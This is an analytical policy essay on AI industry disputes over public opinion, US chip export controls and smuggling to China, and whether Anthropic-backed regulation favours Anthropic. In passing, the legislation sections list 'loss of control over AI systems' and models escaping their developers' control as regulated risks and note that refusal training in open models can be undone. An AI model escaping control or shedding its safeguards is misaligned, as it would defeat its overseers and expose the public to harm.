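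Meta's commercial interest in optimistic AI forecasts is at least as clear as Anthropic's in pessimistic ones, though a company's interest in a forecast doesn't make it false. Zuckerberg called his rivals' secrecy dangerous in an interview meant to promote Muse, Meta's new personal agent, and the company reportedly hopes to take a small cut of Muse users' transactions. Platformer, whose author has disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described the August essay as "facile, self-serving".

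### Public opinion and the "crisis of trust"

When the investor Gavin Baker told his story about Amodei in August, he also accused Amodei of turning Americans against AI. Baker feared that this hostility was increasing opposition to data centres and would endanger the country's lead.

Pew Research Center surveys give his claim little support, at least through mid-2025. Pew asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38% of about 11,000 respondents in December 2022, 52% of 11,201 in early August 2023 and 50% of 5,023 in June 2025.

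Nearly all the increase therefore came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few Americans had probably heard of Amodei. Warnings from the wider industry may have contributed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But millions of people were also using a chatbot for the first time and wondering about their jobs, and the survey cannot separate these causes. Over the next two years Amodei became much better known, and concern stayed level. However, the survey question does not mention catastrophe, and these figures do not measure the effect of his warnings in 2026.

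Zuckerberg does not seem to share Baker's explanation, at least for data centres. He blamed the backlash partly on speculators who obtain a site only to sell it to a large AI company. His response is to put money into the affected areas, including through a fund that starts with $1 billion for the American communities where Meta has data centres. He often mentions a Louisiana parish where teachers received $50,000 bonuses from the tax revenue. If he is right about why neighbours object, they would object just as much without Amodei's warnings about extinction.

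Amodei instead blamed a "crisis of trust," which he said "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not end. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the enormous benefits they promised. People would change their minds, he thought, when AI did something like cure cancer. This explanation is more modest than most of what the two sides have said about each other, though it also suits Amodei because it spreads the blame across the whole industry. But the Pew figures don't support it, since a person can worry about AI without distrusting the companies that make it.

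An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Pollsters could show one of Amodei's warnings to half of a large random sample and an unrelated text to the other half, then ask everyone the same questions about AI and the companies that make it. If Baker is right, the people who read the warning should be noticeably more hostile to AI. If the two groups are about equally hostile, and in both groups people who distrust the companies tend to be more hostile to AI, Amodei's explanation would be more plausible.

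## Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

Huang calls the chip controls a failure, and Amodei credits them with much of America's lead. Outsiders can partly check who is right. The controls have slowed Chinese AI only if they left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and if that shortage made their models worse or delayed them. Huang's account also depends on Huawei having grown because of the controls. Smugglers and foreign data centres may also have supplied so many chips that the controls hardly mattered.

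Most figures on whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI come from people with a stake in the answer. The figures also describe what happened under the controls, while the dispute is about what would have happened without them.

### How short of chips Chinese developers are

Nobody in the dispute denies that China has much less computing power than the United States. Estimates of the gap differ mainly because they measure different things. The figure of a tenth that Patel put to Huang compares what China could produce with what the United States has. Anthropic's figure of 4% for 2026 compares Huawei's output with that of Nvidia, which supplies much of the world. Neither figure counts the foreign chips that Chinese companies already own or rent, so both probably overstate the shortage.

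Chinese developers have complained of limited computing power. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese companies had at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. According to Bloomberg, he explained that American developers could devote vast amounts of computing power to research, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve customers.

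In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to using less computation in training. This is better evidence than a general complaint about chips, which a company that has fallen behind may find convenient to make. It is more specific, and DeepSeek had little to gain from admitting a weakness in a paper meant to show how good the model was.

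Chinese buyers also go to great trouble to get Nvidia's chips, sometimes buying them through intermediaries in Malaysia, which suggests that they don't have enough good processors. Some may have enough chips from Huawei and simply prefer Nvidia's software, but the controls still make it harder for them to get the chips they want.

### What Huawei can make

Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He enforced the controls, so he had a reason to prefer a low number. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Huang said in April 2026 that Huawei had shipped millions.

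Part of the disagreement may be about counting. Each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so a count of dies is twice as high as a count of chips. Huang may also have included several models made over several years. Patel estimates that a 910C does between a third and a half of the work of an H200, so 600,000 of them would do the work of 200,000 to 300,000 H200s.

Huawei also did not make all its dies in China. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had unknowingly produced more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through shell companies. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs if every die worked. Some of the growth that Huang cites as proof that China can manage without foreign technology therefore depended on dies made abroad and obtained in breach of the controls.

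Once that stock runs out, Huawei has to rely on Chinese factories, which lack the best chipmaking machines. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory would soon limit Huawei more than processors would.

The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on chipmaking machines and memory stop it from serving them all. Huang talks about the customers, while Amodei talks about the machines. It is consistent to think that the chip ban helped Huawei and that the controls as a whole held it back.

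It is also hard to say how much Huawei would have grown without the controls. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in 2018, four years before the ban on AI chips. But Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and soon cut it off from TSMC, so American pressure had probably made it more determined well before 2022.

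Beijing's conduct since mid-2025 suggests that it would protect Huawei whatever Washington did. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large Chinese companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026, the same week that BIS opened the way to licences for H200s, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents the chips were not permitted. Nvidia later blamed Chinese restrictions for unsold H200s in a filing, which indicates that the discouragement continued in some form.

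Beijing means to keep the Chinese market for Huawei, so lifting the controls would not win it back. This hurts Huang's case more than Amodei's. But without the 2022 controls, Beijing might have expected its supply of American chips to last and never tried so hard to replace them, though there is no way to test this.

### How far Chinese models trail

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured how long Chinese models took to match American models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models had been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July 2026, which gives no sign that the gap has grown since January.

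The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI can test only publicly available models, and American laboratories have withheld some of their strongest, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Chinese developers can also train their models on an American model's answers, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this. A developer that catches up this way will find it harder to take the lead.

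Even so, seven months is surprisingly short. Amodei guessed that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach the same level about 20 months later. A seven-month delay would mean it had a little less than half its rival's computing power. So either Chinese developers have much more computing power than the usual estimates imply, or they make up for the shortage in other ways, such as copying, having better engineers or using a larger share of their chips for training.

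The gap is also weak evidence of the controls' effect, because Chinese models already trailed American ones before October 2022. The early controls were weak. Nvidia responded to them with the H800, a slightly slower version of the H100, and sold it in China until Washington banned it a year later. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime, and the chips last for several years, so a model that DeepSeek released in 2025 might well have run on chips the company bought legally in 2023.

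### The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

Chinese developers may also have more computing power because restricted chips reach them anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. They write for SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip supply chain and sells its data to subscribers. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Huang.)

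The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each one uses. An H100 or H200 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million chips. Blackwell chips need roughly 2 kilowatts each on the same basis, so the same power would run about 750,000. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power of the chips themselves, the totals would be up to twice as high.

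Any of these numbers would be large. 1.1 million is 22 times the 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. It is also several times the H200 equivalent of Huawei's planned output for 2026, though SemiAnalysis's total may have built up over several years.

The public evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan, which makes most AI servers or the chips inside them, records exports by the country it ships them to, while China records imports by the country where they were made. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

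That gap doesn't prove smuggling, because import and export figures never match exactly and the customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China and which also pass through Malaysia. So the analysts divided the value of the shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units. The average was $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. It rose steeply in 2026 and passed the American average. On this basis they found at least $11 billion of trade in 2026.

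Judging by the prices, many of these were probably AI servers, but an average can't show how many, or which chips they contained. The statistics also support only part of the headline figure. For $11 billion, a buyer could get 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. With the usual eight processors per server, that is 220,000 chips, which would use 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. More than two thirds of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders cannot check. One of its methods is to compare the chips leaving factories with those in known data centres outside China and to treat much of the difference as smuggled. But some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unreported data centres.

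The analysts' estimate is the most detailed one available, although they go too far in calling the public statistics "infallible". Only a very large error would mean the trade is trivial. They also left some routes out of the $11 billion, including re-exports from the United States, which they believe are the largest source.

If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei underestimated the smugglers when he doubted that they could hide $10 billion of trade. At the price Anthropic used in its 2025 filing, 1.1 million H100s would cost about $26 billion. Part of the trade was visible in public statistics, but for a long time nobody stopped it.

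China's customs service evidently recorded many of these servers as they came in. The shipments broke American law, but not necessarily Chinese law. Beijing seems to have been stricter with the H200s that Washington had licensed than with the servers Washington had banned, perhaps because the banned servers had better chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips outside China by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance telling exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was based. But a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the chips itself and rent them to a Chinese customer.

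The government moved against this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that such a rule was close and might help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which is odd because the bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

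*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

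"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can still rent the equivalent of about 760 H200s from a data centre without triggering the rule. The limit applies jointly to data centres that share work over a network, so a developer that wanted 50,000 chips would need about 65 unconnected sites. That would not work for training one large model, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly, but it might work for serving customers, because each request can go to a different site.

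The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In effect, the Trump administration brought back a version of the licensing it had condemned in Biden's diffusion rule, but for only these five countries. The same document formally repealed the diffusion rule, which the government had never enforced.

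The controls have gaps. The restriction on renting does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or suggest a product. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs huge recommender systems and trains frontier models, so an inspector would have to work out which of the two it was using a rented chip for. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules presumably do little to restrict those chips, since they never leave the country.

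Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. The rule already seems to have affected the trade. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. They add that data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips and that banks have suspended loans for such projects.

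### Megaspeed and Nvidia's denials

The rule appeared while American investigators were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with priority access to Nvidia's chips. They suspected it of helping China to obtain restricted ones.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November (Nvidia, 2026). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump had called for his return the day before. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but Trump wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls.

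Nvidia's earlier statements about smuggling matter more to the argument about chips than the affair does. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted, and that Nvidia's systems were too heavy to carry off in a backpack. A few weeks earlier, Nvidia's spokesperson had mocked Anthropic's claims about smuggling as "tall tales".

Huang's later testimony makes those statements look much less credible. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he told senators he first learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) adds that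 investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, the month Huang told reporters there was no evidence.

An investigation isn't proof, so he may have believed what he said. But a chief executive who knew the government was investigating a major customer could have said he didn't know whether there was anything to find, instead of assuring people there wasn't.

He was still denying it on 1 December, when he gave a closed interview to two House committees. His written statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". By the end of the day he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees. The Republicans' summary, as Gioino relays it, lists things he did not know or could not recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed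 and why it had stopped. The Information claimed in a headline that his ties to Alice Huang had enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China.

Two days later Huang made the admission in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and said it could not control where its chips went after a sale. In her opening statement, transcribed by Hendrix, Senator Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people". ABC News reported that lawmakers also saw differences between his account and the testimony of Nvidia's general counsel.

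Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, which gives it a partial defence. BIS can send these letters to formally tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. If Nvidia is right, the government suspected Megaspeed for a year or more but left Nvidia free to sell to it. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025.

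Megaspeed may not have diverted any chips. The company denies wrongdoing, and The Straits Times reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of offences relating to it. Huang's admission was about Nvidia's chips in general. It confirms that smuggling happens, as Anthropic said in 2025, but doesn't show how much.

### Why both sides can use the same facts

People who think controls cannot work see a million smuggled chips as a reason to give up on them, because the buyers got what they wanted and honest American companies lost the sales. The senators drew the opposite conclusion. Scott told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". In his view, the controls have barely been tested, because the government hardly enforced them for years.

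A rough comparison suggests that the controls kept out more chips than got through. Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion a year. If $11 billion of servers were smuggled in during 2026, they replaced about a fifth of that. The true share could be a good deal higher, because SemiAnalysis calls its $11 billion figure a minimum and Huang had a reason to give a high estimate of the lost market. Including rented chips would raise it further. But smuggling and rental would have to be several times larger than the public statistics show to have cancelled out the controls completely.

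Smuggling on this scale also weakens the argument, often made by Huang's supporters, that China's good models prove it can do without American chips. If Chinese developers had hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips, their models partly reflect what those chips can do. The seven-month gap is therefore a poor guide to what a well-enforced ban would achieve, since the gap might grow if the chips stopped arriving.

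The November rule gives researchers a chance to test whether the controls only needed enforcing. If so, the value of the servers that China records as imports from Taiwan should fall in 2027, and Chinese companies should have to pay more to buy or rent Nvidia chips. If smugglers can always find another route, shipments through Malaysia will drop, but shipments through some country outside the rule will rise by a similar amount. Prices would be the better measure, because a real shortage would probably raise them even if smugglers falsified customs forms.

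Testing whether the bans helped Huawei grow requires a different comparison. China has been trying to replace foreign suppliers of many kinds of chip, including simple ones for cars and household appliances, which American companies can mostly still sell there. If Chinese firms gained market share about as fast in those chips as in AI chips, the government's industrial policy would explain most of Huawei's growth. If they gained much faster in AI chips, especially in the months after each new American ban, Huang would have a strong case. The comparison isn't perfect, since Beijing may care more about AI, and AI chips are much harder to make.

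To measure the effect on models, researchers could compare Chinese developers with each other. The rule should hurt those that rent most of their computing power abroad far more than those that own their chips in China. Both groups have access to similar engineers and the same published research, so if the renters fall behind the owners after February 2027, the most likely reason would be the loss of chips. If both groups keep pace with the American laboratories, either computing power matters less than Amodei thinks or the renters have found another supply. Developers take months to train and release a model, so the results probably won't be clear until late 2027 at the earliest.

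## Whether the rules Anthropic supports would favour Anthropic

The charge that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture is partly a claim about what certain laws would do, which anyone can check by reading them. Anthropic has backed state laws in California, New York and Illinois, published a proposal for federal rules and circulated a draft bill in Congress. Most of these texts spare small companies and would cost Anthropic very little. They would be a heavier burden on companies that have only just grown large enough to be covered, and on developers of open-weight models. The draft bill is an exception, because safety advocates complained that it was too lenient on every developer, including Anthropic.

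### The state laws

| | Who it covers | Main duties | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut the model down | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
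| RAISE Act (New York, in force from 2027) | Broadly as in SB 53 | Broadly as in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Anthropic's proposal (June 2026) | Developers above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Public safety framework, risk report every six months, independent evaluation, security programme | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and possible bans on release |

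SB 1047 identified frontier models by the computation used to train them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this one of the best methods available, though imperfect. The bill had no revenue test, but its $100 million threshold for training costs would still have exempted nearly all startups, because few can spend that much on a single model.

Anthropic tried to weaken SB 1047 before giving it qualified support. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and the power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. A company that hoped to use the bill to keep rivals out would have had little reason to ask for a weaker one. But Anthropic was one of the few companies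 the bill would have covered, so it had its own reasons to want a lighter law.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from most of this, but if they train a model above the compute threshold, they must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. The fines apply only to larger companies. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the compute threshold "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology advanced.

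New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found a wider pattern in which the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

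Anthropic has published a safety framework since 2023, so SB 53 mostly required it to continue what it was already doing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks. A competitor without a framework has to write one, so the law raises its costs by more than Anthropic's, which is the effect Salop and Scheffman described. But the added cost is probably a few salaries, for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The maximum fine, $1 million, is also small. Anthropic would take in that amount in about eight minutes at its August 2026 rate of revenue.

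### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic's own proposal went well beyond disclosure. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He expected disclosure to provide the evidence for a better law later. By June 2026 he thought that evidence existed, chiefly in the hacking ability of Mythos Preview.

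In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asked for rules on four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers would test their models for these risks and publish the results. An independent evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the report.

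The revenue threshold is higher than the one Anthropic first suggested. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, from July 2025, exempted startups and gave companies 30 days to correct a violation. At the time, Anthropic suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A year later it proposed $500 million, the figure California had adopted in the meantime. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would probably not have accepted a fivefold increase.

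Sacks's objection that an AI agency would create long queues for approval does not fit this proposal well, because nothing in the text makes a developer wait for permission. The developer would publish its test results when it released a model, and the evaluator would review the developer's six-monthly risk report. The agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei probably encouraged the misunderstanding by saying that AI regulation should resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which does make manufacturers wait for a certificate.

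Anthropic left open how the government should stop a dangerous model. It listed possible remedies, including fines, a ban on releasing further models and orders to restrict models already in use. The agency might impose these itself or have to ask a court to do so. Anthropic suggested lawmakers could start with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

One clause would help Anthropic commercially, fairly directly, by giving developers official channels for reporting "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. The clause also has a security purpose, because the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a competitor can also use distillation to produce a cheap substitute for Claude, and the government would help Anthropic detect it.

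### What compliance would cost

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these rules would cost a developer. If they cost every covered company $10 million a year, regardless of size, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its revenue, based on its reported annual rate of $65 billion. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2%, and an exempt company would spend nothing.

The companies just above the line would suffer most. If a developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, it makes about $50 million on revenue just below $500 million. Once it crosses the line, it has to pay the $10 million, so it needs revenue of $600 million to make $50 million again. Anywhere in between, it would make more profit by staying just below the line. It also has to compete with exempt companies that are nearly as large.

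This is a flaw, but it probably wouldn't affect any one company for long. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would go from $500 million to $600 million in about three months. Many AI developers also lose money and care more about growth than about this year's profit. Congress could reduce the jump by charging developers for evaluation in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's proposal would allow this, since it suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund.

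The $1 billion spending test affects a different kind of challenger, a startup that has raised several billion dollars but has almost nothing to sell. It would escape most of SB 53, but Anthropic's proposal would cover it fully. The direct cost of $10 million should be bearable, since it is at most 1% of such a company's research budget. A delay might cost more. A company that earns all of its $500 million in annual revenue from one model would lose about $42 million in sales if it went a month without that model.

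The compute threshold exempts fewer companies than it seems to. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many startups could afford that, and Anthropic's proposal would exempt them only because of its revenue and spending tests. Reaching the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million.

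The effect of any such threshold depends on what a developer has to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that thresholds need clear accounting standards, or developers might game them. For instance, a company that trains on another model's answers uses far less computation and might stay below the threshold with a model nearly as capable as the original. Progress can also bring capable models below a threshold. If Amodei is right that the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would need a quarter of that in 2027.

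Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. That would make sense for safety, but it could weaken protection for small companies. If lawmakers replaced the financial tests as well, a ten-person company with a dangerous model would have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic. Critics who say Anthropic's rules would crush startups would then have a much better case.

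### Open-weight models

Anthropic's June proposal does not mention open-weight models. A developer's duties would be the same whether or not it published its weights, but the consequences would differ. If an agency ordered Anthropic to restrict a dangerous version of Claude, Anthropic could cut off access the same day. Meta could not do this with Muse Spark Open, because people already have copies. An agency would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release, and Meta might wait longer than Anthropic to release a model with the same abilities.

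The risk test would have a similar effect. Under the proposal, the agency would judge whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose a closed model and an open one could give equally good advice on making a virus more dangerous. The closed model's developer can count its filters, its monitoring of suspicious users and its ability to ban them. The open model's developer can count little except the model's training to refuse, which a skilled user can undo. The agency could apply the same standard to both and approve only the closed one.

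Disclosure laws such as SB 53 hardly raise this problem, because a developer can describe an open model as easily as a closed one. SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down, raised it more sharply. Legislators limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled, but critics still feared that a developer would be responsible for what strangers did with altered versions. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the AI bills Newsom signed in 2026 contain no such "kill switch", but Representative Ted Lieu wants one in federal law. If the federal requirement applied to every copy, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model.

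Amodei answered the critics by saying that every sufficiently capable model should face the same tests and weaker models should face none. That standard is stricter than Anthropic's June proposal, which exempts any developer below the revenue and spending thresholds, however capable its model. An open model built on a small budget could therefore be as dangerous as a covered model and need no test.

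Enforcement would be harder still against foreign developers. An American agency could fine Meta or stop it from releasing a model, but it could do little to a Beijing company that has no American assets and posts its weights online. If the rules held back Meta's open models but left Chinese ones available, they would improve safety less than Anthropic hopes. They would also help Anthropic's sales less than its critics suppose, because Claude would still compete with free Chinese models.

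### Why three rivals agreed on testing

By July 2026 other leading developers had joined Anthropic in asking for outside tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan within five weeks, and that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic called Hassabis's plan "excellent".

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman disagreed about who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases. Hassabis proposed an industry body like FINRA, whose reviews would start as voluntary and might later become compulsory. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

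One explanation is that all three had seen the same evidence. Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the Hugging Face break-in both became known between April and July. People who run laboratories see such results before anyone else, so they could plausibly have become worried at about the same time.

The agreement would also suit three established companies that sell access to closed models. Axios pointed out that they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for startups and open-source developers. Altman's plan seems the most worrying for newcomers, because its forum would have the power to deny them access to markets.

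But the three plans target a small class of very capable models, so they would do little to keep out most startups. Axios also reported that Elon Musk praised Hassabis's proposal. Musk's company xAI was still trying to catch up with the other three and would have had reason to object if the plan had looked like a barrier. His support is only weak evidence that it isn't one, since xAI can afford any test.

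The companies had another reason to want rules, which had little to do with newcomers. The US government had intervened twice that summer without a settled procedure, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that expects the government to interfere anyway will usually prefer a known process with a right of appeal. This explains the timing better than a wish to suppress competition, which the companies could have had in any year.

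The details of OpenAI's plan partly support this view. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the testing. Preemption would quickly free the company from state laws, while the tests would come later, after policymakers had done most of the work of developing them.

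### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

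Independent evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to tell it about an imminent risk. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, their bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least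 bothersome checks at the lowest price.

Hashim also thought the bill would make it very hard to stop a dangerous model. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim thought some parts of the bill were better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

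*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government. Cimino defended the aim of the court procedure but accepted that the bill could improve. He compared the power to block a model with existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said a power this large needed protection against abuse. But he agreed that the standard of proof for using the power should not be so high that nobody could use it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

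Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that even in workplace law, an official can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. Cimino's comparison therefore helps Anthropic less than it first appears to, unless the revised bill also allows such orders without warning.

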